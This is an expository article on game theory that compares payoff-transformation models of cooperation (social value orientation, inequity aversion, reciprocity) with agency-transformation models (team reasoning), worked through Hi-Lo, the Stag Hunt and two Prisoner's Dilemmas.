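# Payoff transformation and agency transformation in models of cooperative agents

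## Games, payoffs and the problem of cooperation

Economists, psychologists and philosophers use two kinds of model, payoff transformation and agency transformation, to explain why agents cooperate. In a payoff transformation, each agent still chooses for itself, but it tries to maximize a payoff that includes some concern for how others fare. In an agency transformation, each agent works out what the group should do and then does its part. The two often predict the same behaviour, so telling them apart takes some care, and much of the dispute is about whether payoff transformation can explain all the cooperation that agency transformation explains. The question also arises for artificial agents that learn by trial and error, because their trainers can include other agents' interests in the reward.

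### Games and best replies

Both kinds of model start from game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put into general mathematical form in 1944. *Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) defines a game as any interaction in which two or more decision makers, called players, choose between ways of acting, the outcome depends on all their choices, and each player has consistent preferences among the outcomes. The games below have two players, each with two possible actions, and neither knows the other's choice when choosing.

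A payoff matrix sets out such a game as a table. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where the two meet holds a number for each of them, the row player's first. Here is the Hi-Lo game:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Colman and Gold use a fire to illustrate the problem. Two neighbours enter a burning building from different sides. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. Each neighbour has time to reach only one room, and a rescue succeeds only if both go to the same one. The payoffs are the number of children saved.

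A player's best reply to the other player's action is the action that gives the highest payoff against it. In Hi-Lo, the best reply to High is High (2 instead of 0) and the best reply to Low is Low (1 instead of 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions that are best replies to each other, so no player gains by changing only his or her own action. Hi-Lo has two equilibria in which players don't randomize, one where both choose High and one where both choose Low. The first is payoff-dominant, meaning that it is better for every player than any other equilibrium.

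The usual argument that rational players will end up in a Nash equilibrium goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Standard theory assumes that players act in their own best interests as they see them, and that this fact and the game itself are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Suppose that exactly one combination of actions is rational. Each player can then foresee what the other will do. If a player's action in that combination were not a best reply to the other's, that player would be acting against his or her own interests, which contradicts the assumption. So a uniquely rational combination must be a Nash equilibrium. However, the argument does not show that a game with several equilibria has a uniquely rational combination.

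### The circle in Hi-Lo

Hi-Lo illustrates that gap. Suppose the row player thinks her partner will choose High with probability p. Her expected payoff is 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better if p is above 1/3. To find p, she has to predict what her partner will do. She knows that he is rational, and a rational partner chooses High if he thinks the probability that she will choose High is above 1/3. So she needs to know what he expects of her. But he knows only that she is rational too, and what a rational player in her position does is what she was trying to work out. Asking what she expects him to expect her to do adds no new information.

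The same circular reasoning supports Low equally well. If each player expects the other to choose Low, Low is the right choice for both, and the assumptions do not rule out those expectations. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this a vicious circle. Larger stakes do not remove the circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* has a version that pays each player 10 if both choose High and 1 if both choose Low. High is then better whenever p, the probability that the other player chooses High, exceeds 1/11, but the players cannot derive even that much confidence from each other's rationality.

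The formal theory does not allow a player to choose High on the grounds that both players prefer the outcome, though people tend to feel that it should. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, answers the same objection about a related game. Gold explains that a player compares her own two actions given what she expects her partner to do, and cannot choose between whole outcomes because no outcome is hers alone to pick. Yet in experiments by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, cited by Colman and Gold, virtually all players chose High. The theory lacks an account of the reasoning that makes High the right choice.

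### The Stag Hunt

A related game is the Stag Hunt. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) traces it to a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about men hunting a deer. Each man knows that he must stay at his post, but would leave it to chase a passing hare. In the version used here, hunters get 4 each if they both go for stag, a hunter who goes for stag alone gets nothing, and a hunter who goes for rabbit gets 3 whatever the other does.

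| | Stag | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Rabbit | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

As in Hi-Lo, there are two equilibria, joint stag and joint rabbit, and standard theory gives no ground for expecting one over the other, even though joint stag is payoff-dominant. Unlike in Hi-Lo, the inferior option is safe, because rabbit pays the same whatever the other hunter does. Gold gives the general condition that a hunter should choose stag only if she thinks the other will do so with a probability above (r − q)/(s − q), where s is the payoff from joint stag, r the payoff from rabbit and q the payoff from hunting stag alone. With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 respectively, the threshold is 3/4.

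John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made this thought precise as risk dominance. In a symmetric game of this size, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, rabbit yields 3 on average and stag yields 2. In Hi-Lo, High is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. This makes Hi-Lo the cleaner case, because nothing favors Low and best-reply reasoning still cannot exclude it.

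Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that if the hunters agree beforehand to hunt stag, the agreement may be worthless unless someone can enforce it. He used a version of the game with payoffs of 9 for joint stag, 8 for hunting rabbit alone, 7 for joint rabbit and 0 for hunting stag alone. With these payoffs, each hunter wants the other to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, so her promise to hunt stag carries no information about her plans. His argument is weaker when the payoffs are 4, 3 and 0, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbit gets 3 either way and gains nothing by misleading the other.

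### Two Prisoner's Dilemmas

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, illustrate it with a stock that renews itself, such as fish in the sea. Each of two people can take a moderate or a large catch this season. Whatever the other does, each gets more over two seasons by taking a large catch. But if both do, they deplete the stock so badly that each ends up with less than if both had taken a moderate catch.

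Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects against a cooperator receives the highest, called the temptation, and the cooperator receives the lowest, called the sucker's payoff. The payoff for mutual cooperation is the second highest, and the payoff for mutual defection is the third. Usually, the two players' combined payoff must also be larger when both cooperate than when one exploits the other.

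Dilemma A has the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 (temptation, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, sucker's payoff), which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard:

| Dilemma A | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dilemma B has the values 4, 3, 2 and −2:

| Dilemma B | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Defect | 4, −2 | 2, 2 |

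An action is dominant if it yields a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. Defection is dominant in both games. In Dilemma A it yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector; in Dilemma B it yields 4 instead of 3 and 2 instead of −2. A player therefore needs no beliefs about what her partner will do, and the circular reasoning that causes the trouble in Hi-Lo does not arise. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the outcome standard theory prescribes, but both players would be better off if they both cooperated. Promises to cooperate do not change this, because a player who trusts her partner's promise still does best to defect.

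The two dilemmas are the same problem for players who care only about their own payoffs, but they differ in the pair's combined payoffs. Compared with mutual defection, a lone cooperator raises the combined payoff from 2 to 5 in Dilemma A and lowers it from 4 to 2 in Dilemma B. This difference matters once a player gives weight to the other's payoff.

Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* that some people cooperate even when they play once, anonymously, for real money, contrary to what the analysis prescribes. In three experiments with 1,993 participants, their most robust result was that cooperation rises with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. A player who cared only about the money would defect in every one of those games, however large that gain.

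### Material payoffs and utilities

Whether such behaviour conflicts with game theory depends on whether the numbers in the matrix are material payoffs or utilities, which are easily confused. A material payoff is what a player objectively gains from an outcome, usually money or points, leaving aside any concern for others. A utility is a number that represents everything the player cares about in the outcome, and so determines the choice. Gächter and colleagues state that the entries in their matrices are material payoffs and that they make no claim about how these relate to utility. Game theory is about utilities, so the prescriptions above hold if the numbers are utilities, or if they are material payoffs and each player cares only about his or her own.

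A Prisoner's Dilemma in utilities therefore need not involve selfish people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogota. An aid agency gives most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Naming her own city is the dominant action for each saint, but when both do so, the children each cares about get less food than if the saints had named each other's cities.

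Someone who cooperates in a game whose money payoffs form a dilemma may therefore not be facing a dilemma at all. According to Gold, the economist Ken Binmore regards the argument for rational cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". If the payoffs really determine choice, a rational player defects, more or less by definition. If she cooperates, the theorist had the wrong payoffs and must first find the game she was actually playing.

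Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, applies the same idea to laboratory experiments. An experimenter gives the subjects a game protocol, which consists of the rules and their material consequences. The protocol becomes a game only when the subjects' preferences are added, and experimenters have mostly assumed those preferences without measuring them. In Weibull's example, a proposer either splits a sum equally or claims 90 per cent of it. The responder can accept or reject the 90 per cent claim, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer claims 90 per cent and the responder accepts. Early commentators took the generous offers made by real proposers as a failure of equilibrium theory, but Weibull objects that the experiments tested the theory together with other assumptions, including that the responder prefers a small share to nothing. If she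 would rather reject, and the proposer knows it, the theory predicts an equal split even when the proposer wants to keep as much as he can.

This solution lets a theorist fit almost any choice by picking the utilities after seeing the behaviour. That is not a problem on one influential reading, which comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. It defines an agent's utility as whatever the agent's behaviour consistently makes more likely, so "agents maximize utility" is true by definition. Other theorists want game theory to describe how people reason. For them, altered utilities explain something only if there is independent evidence for the alteration. The circularity in Hi-Lo is also a real problem for them, since people who choose High presumably reach that choice somehow.

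### Two answers

One answer is payoff transformation, which replaces the material payoffs with ones that include concern for other players, while each player still chooses individually. People differ in the weight they give to their own payoffs relative to those of others, which psychologists call social value orientation. Economists have proposed other motives, such as a dislike of being either better or worse off than other people, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled. A player in Dilemma A who would feel bad about taking 5 while her partner gets 0 may value that outcome less than one in which both get 3. Cooperation is then her best reply to cooperation. She still asks "What should I do?" and answers by comparing her own actions, given what she expects the other player to do.

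The other answer changes the unit of agency, or who is choosing. Theorists such as Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden hold that a player can use team reasoning, in which she asks "What should *we* do?", finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does her part in it. The best combination is High and High in Hi-Lo and joint stag in the Stag Hunt. In the dilemmas it is mutual cooperation, provided the group ranks one member exploiting the other below 3 each. Payoffs change here too, because the player now ranks outcomes on the group's behalf. Gold describes this as part of a more fundamental change, in which the ranking belongs to a different agent, the group, which chooses a whole combination of actions, while an individual could choose only her own.

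## Payoff transformation: from the given matrix to the effective matrix

The idea that people maximize a mixture of their own and others' interests is older than game theory. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that a person might maximize her own utility plus the other person's utility multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". If the coefficient is 0 she is selfish, and if it is 1 she counts the two of them equally. In 1949 the psychologist Morton Deutsch published a theory of cooperation and competition, in which cooperators can reach their goals only together and competitors only at each other's expense. In 1968 David Messick and Charles McClintock applied motives of this kind to experimental games, suggesting that some players try to maximize their own gain, some the joint gain, and some their lead over the other player. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut built such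 motives into interdependence theory (1978), a general account of how people behave when their actions affect one another's outcomes.

### Given and effective payoffs

Kelley and Thibaut distinguished the given matrix from the effective matrix. The given matrix contains the payoffs that the situation and each person's own needs and skills produce, before anyone takes the other's interests into account. The effective matrix contains the payoffs as the players evaluate them when they choose, and their behaviour follows from it. In a laboratory game, the given matrix is usually the table of money payoffs, and the numbers in the effective matrix are utilities.

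*Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) illustrates this with a man and a woman who share an apartment that needs cleaning. The numbers are ratings of how satisfied each would be, with his listed first.

| Given | She cleans | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans | 3, 5 | −6, 3 |
| He does not | 8, 2 | −1, −5 |

He is better off not cleaning whatever she does, and she is better off cleaning whatever he does, so she cleans alone. But suppose he minds the work less once he realizes that it pleases her, and both of them like doing things together. The effective matrix might then be:

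| Effective | She cleans | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| He cleans | 8, 8 | −5, 0 |
| He does not | 6, 1 | 1, −4 |

Cleaning is still her better action whatever he does, but his best reply is now to clean too, so they clean together. Kelley and Thibaut used an index of how well two people's interests agree, which runs from −1 to 1 like a correlation. Here it rises from 0.16 to 0.61.

Borden chose the second set of numbers to fit the story. To make predictions, a model needs a rule for deriving the effective matrix from the given one. Kelley and Thibaut listed four such rules, which they called outcome transformations: maximize the other's payoff, maximize the joint payoff, minimize the difference between the two payoffs, or maximize that difference. Such a rule can also change who has power over whom. In one of their examples, a parent identifies so completely with a child that the child's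 outcomes become the parent's own. Whatever the child does to please himself now affects the parent's outcomes, which it did not do before.

Their list had two other kinds of transformation, which don't reweigh outcomes. One of them, the transpositional transformation, changes the timing of the choices. If he commits to cleaning and tells her, she no longer has to guess what he will do. This would solve Hi-Lo, because a player who visibly commits to High gives her partner a good reason to choose it too. It would not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is dominant.

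A sequential transformation replaces single actions with policies for a series of occasions, such as taking turns at the cleaning, and the payoffs become long-run averages. Suppose two people play Dilemma A many times, and each either always defects or cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Two copiers average 3 each, while any other pairing averages close to 1 each. A player therefore loses almost nothing by copying and may gain a lot, even though neither player cares about the other. However, in the games described in the previous section, players choose once and simultaneously, so they can use neither timing nor policies, and only outcome transformations matter.

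It isn't clear how literally to take the transformation. Kelley thought that it really happens in a person's mind, while Borden asks whether the two matrices might be only a helpful way of thinking about it. Borden surveyed 17 married and 15 unmarried couples, who rated activities with and without their partners, and he reports strong evidence for transformations despite uncertain measurements. But the models below require a person to give weight to a partner's payoff, and someone can enjoy a chore more in a partner's company without doing that.

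### Social value orientation

Kelley distinguished transformations that a situation provokes from a person's stable tendencies. Social value orientation is one such tendency, though circumstances can shift it. Let x be a player's own material payoff and y the other player's. The table gives the utility u for each orientation, in the form that *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) uses. The last two columns apply it to Dilemma A when a player's partner cooperates, so that she chooses between 3 for each of them and 5 for herself with 0 for her partner.

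| Orientation | Utility | 3 each | 5 for her, 0 for partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | u = x | 3 | 5 |
| Altruistic | u = y | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperative | u = x + y | 6 | 5 |
| Competitive | u = x − y | 0 | 5 |
| Equality-seeking | u = −\|x − y\| | 0 | −5 |

An altruist in this sense cares only about the other player and cooperates in both dilemmas, whatever she expects her partner to do. People sometimes behave as if they had this extreme motive. Colman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Daniel Batson and Nadia Ahmad told participants that their partner in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma had already defected. The experimenters led some participants to feel empathy for the partner, who had recently gone through a painful break-up, and 45 per cent of this group cooperated anyway. Nobody in the control condition did. Those who cooperated could not have been hoping that the partner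 would cooperate too, so a change in how they valued the payoffs is a natural explanation.

Interdependence theorists warn that two people who each maximize only the other's outcome can do badly together. Suppose each person has something worth 3 to its owner and 1 to the other, and can either keep it or give it away. If each maximizes only the other's outcome, both give their item away and end up with 1 each, when they would have had 3 each if both had kept theirs.

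| | Keep | Give |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Give | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Giving always adds 1 to the other player's payoff, so an altruist gives no matter what the other player does. Two altruists end up with 1 each, whereas two selfish players would have kept 3 each. In terms of the altruists' utilities, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like that of the two saints in the previous section. Players who maximize the sum of payoffs don't give, because each gift lowers the total by 2.

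Altruists can also get stuck in a second-best outcome without any wasteful gifts. In one game in *Mutual support in games*, both players get their best payoff if they both choose one action, their second best if they both choose the other, and a bad payoff if they choose differently. Two altruists who expect the second-best outcome will stay there, because switching alone would only hurt the other player.

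Few people are pure altruists, and a more realistic model mixes several concerns. Paul Van Lange's 1999 model makes utility a weighted sum of the player's own payoff, the other's payoff and the equality between them:

u = w₁x + w₂y − w₃|x − y|

On this view, prosocial people put positive weight on both the other's payoff and equality, so they want a large total and an even split. Individualists care about their own payoff, and competitors give the other's payoff negative weight. But Daniel Eek and Tommy Gärling argued in 2006 that prosocial people are mainly averse to inequality and care less about the total. Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006), in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?*, found that individualists also demand equal outcomes when their outcomes depend on someone else. This is hard to reconcile with a model that distinguishes prosocial people by their wish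 for equality.

### Measuring the orientation

Psychologists get independent evidence of these weights by asking questions in which the other person makes no choice, so the answers don't depend on what the participant expects anyone else to do.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a slider measure with six main questions. In each, the participant picks a point on a line of possible allocations between herself and another person. One line runs from 100 for herself and 50 for the other to 50 for herself and 100 for the other. Another fixes her own payoff at 85 and lets her give the other anything from 15 to 85. The researchers average what she allocates to each person, subtract 50 from both averages, and turn the ratio into an angle:

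SVO angle = arctan[(average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)]

Someone who allocates an average of 80 to herself and 70 to the other has an angle of arctan(20/30), or about 34 degrees. Murphy and colleagues count angles between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees as prosocial. Larger angles are altruistic, angles from −12.04 to 22.45 are individualistic, and lower angles are competitive. The boundaries look odd because the six questions cover only part of the possible allocations, so even someone who always gives the other as much as possible scores only 61.39 degrees. A continuous angle is also easy to build into software, and McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave learning agents target angles of this sort in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*.

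Murphy and colleagues tested the slider and two older measures on 56 people at a European university. On average across the measures and sessions, about 59 per cent were classified as prosocial, 35 per cent as individualistic and 3 per cent as competitive. People's slider angles in two sessions a week apart had a correlation of 0.915, against 0.599 for the older measure that also yields an angle. This comparison slightly favours the slider, because the sessions for the older measure were two weeks apart. But *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent assessment with 88 students and a longer interval, also found the slider to be the most reliable on retesting. It also found that the slider sorts random answers unevenly among the types, so careless participants could distort the reported shares.

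The angle can't fully separate the two prosocial motives in Van Lange's model. A participant who wants equality scores 37.48 degrees, which is within the range of 37.09 to 52.91 that one who wants the largest total can score. Murphy and colleagues added nine optional questions to separate the two motives. On these, a participant who wants equality picks points at or near an even split, and one who wants the largest total picks points at the ends of the lines.

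### Inequity aversion and reciprocity

Economists arrived at similar models later, largely because people in experiments kept giving up money in ways that selfish players would not. Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 model of inequity aversion subtracts a penalty for inequality from a player's own payoff, and the penalty depends on who is ahead. With two players:

u = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here α is the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. In Weibull's example, a responder who faces a 90–10 split gets 10 − 80α if she accepts and 0 if she refuses, so she refuses if α is above 1/8.

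The model also covers the player in Dilemma A who feels bad about taking 5 while her partner gets 0. If her partner cooperates, defecting is worth 5 − 5β to her and cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates if β is above 0.4. In Dilemma B the threshold is only 1/6. If she expects her partner to defect, no value of α or β will make her cooperate, because cooperating would lower her payoff and put her behind her partner. Two players with enough inequity aversion therefore have two equilibria in either dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

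Rabin's 1993 model has a different starting point. People will make sacrifices to help those who are kind to them and to punish those who are unkind, and they do so more readily when it costs them less. A player's kindness depends on what she gives her partner compared with what she could have given, in view of what she expects the partner to do. Her utility is:

u = x + (partner's kindness to her) × (1 + her kindness to partner)

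In Dilemma A, Rabin's definition gives cooperation a kindness of 1/2 and defection a kindness of −1/2. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate, and each knows that the other expects this. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 1/2 × 3/2 = 3.75 and defecting 5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5.25, so gratitude isn't enough to make cooperating the better choice. But if the money payoffs are a tenth as large, cooperating is worth 1.05 and defecting 0.75, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the size of the money payoffs, since a player who expects an unkind partner doesn't want to reward him.

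Fehr and Schmidt's utilities, like all the social value orientations above, depend only on the final payoffs, whereas Rabin's also depend on how the payoffs came about. Suppose a proposer offers a responder 2 out of 10. If he could have offered 5, the offer is unkind, and in Rabin's model she may refuse it to punish him. If the rules left him no alternative, the offer is neither kind nor unkind, and she accepts it because 2 is better than nothing. A responder who is only averse to inequity responds the same way in both cases. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference*, report experiments that separate the two motives by looking at how a person's concern for someone else changes when she learns about the other's intentions or past behaviour.

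### Adding the payoffs in the two dilemmas

The cooperative orientation is the simplest transformation that could remove a Prisoner's Dilemma, and whether it does so depends on the numbers. If both players in Dilemma A maximize the sum of the two payoffs, the effective matrix is:

| Dilemma A, summed | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation is now dominant. It yields 6 instead of 5 if the partner cooperates and 5 instead of 2 if the partner defects. The same transformation of Dilemma B gives:

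| Dilemma B, summed | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

Cooperation is still the best reply to cooperation, but the best reply to defection is to defect, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, even though the players now want the same thing.

T is the temptation payoff, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P is the payoff from mutual defection and S is the sucker's payoff. The pair's total is 2R if both cooperate, T + S if only one does, and 2P if neither does. A player who maximizes this total cooperates with a cooperator if 2R is greater than T + S, which is the usual requirement. If T + S is also greater than 2P, she cooperates with a defector too, so cooperation is dominant. This is the case in Dilemma A, where T + S is 5 and 2P is 2. If T + S is less than 2P, the game has two equilibria, as in Dilemma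 B, where T + S is 2 and 2P is 4. A lone cooperator in Dilemma B loses more than her partner gains, so concern for the pair's total is itself a reason not to cooperate alone.

Whether a player cooperates depends on how much weight she gives her partner's payoff. Suppose she maximizes Edgeworth's formula x + wy, where x is her own payoff, y is her partner's, and w is the coefficient of sympathy. She cooperates with a cooperator if w is above (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector if w is above (P − S)/(T − P). In Dilemma A these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/4, so she cooperates whatever her partner does if she values her partner's payoff at more than two thirds of her own. In Dilemma B they are 1/5 and 2, so she returns cooperation if she values her partner's payoff at more than a fifth of her own, but cooperates with a defector only if she values it at more than twice her own.

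A concern for equality can restore the second equilibrium, mutual defection, even in Dilemma A. If a player maximizes x + y − e|x − y|, she gets 5 − 5e from cooperating with a defector and 2 from defecting, so she defects against a defector once e is above 0.6. Cooperation in Dilemma A is therefore safe if players care only about the total, but it depends on trust if they also care enough about equality.

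Summing the payoffs in Dilemma B produces a game equivalent to Hi-Lo, with cooperation as High and defection as Low. Subtracting 2 from every entry and halving the result gives the Hi-Lo matrix, and neither step affects anyone's choices. Each player must again work out what the other expects of her, and summing the payoffs a second time doesn't change this, because it only doubles every number.

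## Agency transformation: choosing one's part in the group's best plan

Two players in Dilemma B who care only about their combined payoff want the same thing but can still end up defecting. Moral philosophers met this problem in the 1960s, because act utilitarians also share one goal. Act utilitarianism tells each person to choose whichever action produces the most total good, given what everyone else does. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), David Hodgson argued that perfectly rational act utilitarians could not even rely on one another's promises. The reasoning is circular, as in Hi-Lo, because a promise gives a person an extra reason to act only if others expect her to keep it, and they can expect that only if she has a reason to keep it.

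Donald Regan illustrated the problem with a game in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people can each push a button or leave it alone. The total good is 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each is doing what act utilitarianism requires, because pushing alone would lower the total from 6 to 0. So everyone can follow the theory perfectly and still produce less good than they could have. Regan proposed that each person find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do her part in the cooperators' best plan, given how everyone else behaves.

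### The steps of team reasoning

Sugden brought a similar idea into economics in papers published in 1993, 2000 and 2003. Bacharach developed his version in a 1999 paper and in *Beyond Individual Choice*, which he left unfinished when he died in 2002. Gold and Sugden edited the book for publication in 2006. Sugden wanted to explain how people cooperate for mutual advantage, while Bacharach wanted a general formal model.

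In Bacharach's model, as Hofmeyr and Ross (2019) describe it in *Team Agency and Conditional Games*, a function U ranks the combinations of actions that a set of agents could carry out, according to how good they are for the group. A director outside the group finds the combination with the highest U and tells each agent his or her part, which the agent then performs. Bacharach called team reasoning "do-it-yourself direction" because each member works out the best combination alone, identifies her own part in it and performs that part. One of his examples is the offside trap in football, where the defenders all run forward at once to leave the attackers offside.

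In a two-player game, this procedure leads both players to the best combination if four conditions hold:

1. Each player identifies with the pair, which means that she thinks of it as a single unit pursuing an objective.
2. Each wants to maximize the same team utility, U.
3. Exactly one combination of actions maximizes U.
4. All of this is common knowledge.

If U is the players' average payoff, its value in Hi-Lo is 2 when both choose High, 1 when both choose Low and 0 otherwise, so each player chooses High. She doesn't need to estimate the probability that her partner will choose High, so she avoids the circular reasoning in which each player's choice depends on the other's. In Dilemma A, U is 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 if only one player defects and 1 for mutual defection, so each player cooperates. Defection is still dominant for an individual, but dominance is a relation between one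 player's two actions, and a team reasoner compares the four combinations of both players' actions. In Dilemma B, the corresponding values are 3, 1 and 2, so each player again cooperates.

Team reasoners do still need beliefs about each other. As Gold points out, what a team reasoner should do depends on whether her partner identifies with the group, though not on a separate prediction of his action. It might seem that the theory has only moved the problem, by assuming common knowledge of how the partner reasons. But standard theory also assumes common knowledge of how the players reason, and in Hi-Lo that assumption doesn't lead to an answer. (Bacharach also worked out what a team reasoner should do when her partner may not be one, whereas Sugden thinks she should not act on team reasoning without assurance about him.)

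Bacharach thought that people do not choose to identify with a group; it happens to them. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning: Theory and Evidence*, compare his idea to the drawing that looks like either a goblet or two faces, but never both at once. A player sees the game as a problem "for me" or "for us", and her reasoning follows from that. Bacharach expected a game to prompt group thinking more often if it has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as Hi-Lo and the dilemmas do. He expected this to happen less often if a player could gain by double-crossing a partner who is doing his part, which is possible in the dilemmas but not in Hi-Lo. For Sugden, a player who sees the game as a problem for the group still has to decide whether to endorse team reasoning.

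### When the best plans tie

If two combinations tie for best, the third condition fails. Suppose two people each name heads or tails and win 1 each if they match. Both ways of matching are best for the pair, so neither person can work out what to say from the rule "do your part in the best plan". In experiments most people say heads, but the payoffs do not explain why. Gold and Colman acknowledge that the theory is not well developed for such cases.

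One way forward is to rank only the plans that the players can carry out. Karpus and Gold discuss a game with four options in which players get 10 each if they match on A, B or C, 9 each if they match on D, and nothing otherwise. The players don't see the letters and can tell the options apart only by their payoffs. If both aim for 10, each has to pick one of three identical options at random, so they match a third of the time, for an expected payoff of about 3.33 each. If both choose D, they get 9 each for certain. D is therefore their best available plan, even though three other outcomes would be better for both. Unless the players like taking risks, this would remain true as long as matching on D gave each of them more than 3.33.

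### What the group is trying to achieve

The average payoff is only one possible team utility, and it has two weaknesses, which Karpus and Radzvilas (2014), in *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, set out. The first is that it can ask one member to give up everything for another. They alter a Prisoner's Dilemma so that the row player has more to gain from defecting:

| Altered dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
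|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players' average payoff is highest, at 2.5, when the row player defects and the column player cooperates. A column player who reasoned for the team would therefore knowingly take 0 so that her partner could have 5. Karpus and Radzvilas doubt that strangers would agree to this. People make sacrifices for those they love, but Karpus and Radzvilas think the players' individual payoffs should already include that concern.

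The second weakness is that an average requires a common unit. Utilities represent one person's preferences, and multiplying them all by 2 leaves those preferences unchanged. But doubling the row player's utilities in Dilemma A raises the average for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4.5 and the average when she alone defects from 2.5 to 5. The group's best plan changes from mutual cooperation to her defecting alone, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This problem disappears if the payoffs are amounts of money that matter equally to everyone.

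Bacharach later proposed that the team's ranking would probably be Paretian, meaning that the team prefers one outcome to another if it is better for at least one member and worse for none. This criterion requires no common unit for members' payoffs, and it is enough to select High in Hi-Lo. In Dilemma A, it only ranks mutual defection below mutual cooperation. It doesn't rank mutual cooperation against one player exploiting the other, because the exploiter prefers exploitation. Bacharach expected principles of fairness to settle some of these cases, but he offered this as a hypothesis to test. He also allowed that a group's objective could harm some of its members, because he thought group identification might explain why people die for nationalist movements.

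Sugden rejects that possibility because he thinks people team reason to benefit each other. In a 2015 paper he measured each player's benefit relative to her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. An outcome is mutually beneficial if everyone gets more than this and everyone's participation is needed to achieve it. In Dilemma A a player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so only mutual cooperation qualifies. It is also the only outcome that qualifies in the altered dilemma. But in Hi-Lo neither player can guarantee more than 0, so both choosing Low qualifies as well as both choosing High. Gold and Colman note that this version of Sugden's theory no longer singles out the payoff-dominant outcome, although doing so was the original attraction of team reasoning.

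Karpus and Radzvilas combined mutual benefit with efficiency in a measure that Karpus and Gold describe. Each player's payoffs are rescaled so that her worst outcome is 0 and her best is 100, and her gain from an outcome is the amount by which it exceeds her maximin payoff. The mutual benefit is the smaller of the two players' gains, and the team seeks the outcome that maximizes it. In Dilemma A, mutual cooperation is worth 60 to each player on this scale and the maximin payoff is 20, so the mutual benefit is 40. If one player exploits the other, the victim falls below 20 and there is no mutual benefit. In Hi-Lo, the mutual benefit is 100 if both choose High and 50 if both choose Low, so the team chooses High. Doubling one player's utilities does not change these results. However, the rescaling relies on the substantial assumption that the distance from worst to best is equally important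 for everyone.

Of the four proposals, all but Sugden's later one recommend High in Hi-Lo, and all but the bare Paretian ranking recommend mutual cooperation in Dilemma A. They disagree more in less symmetrical games. This gives the theory the same weakness as payoff transformation, because a theorist who may choose the team utility after seeing the behaviour can fit much of it. Karpus and Gold make the related point that experiments test both whether people team reason and whether the experimenter has correctly identified what they want as a team.

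### Team reasoners and benefactors

Every version of team reasoning introduces a new utility, as payoff transformation does, but Gold argues that the two start from different payoffs. Payoff transformation turns a player's material payoffs into the payoffs that govern her individual choices, and team reasoning turns those into the payoffs that govern the group's choices. A player can therefore go through both changes. Suppose two players in Dilemma A each value the other's payoff at a tenth of their own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3.3 to each, defecting against a cooperator 5, cooperating with a defector 0.5, and mutual defection 1.1. Even with their sympathy counted, they are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they can still ask what they should do as a pair.

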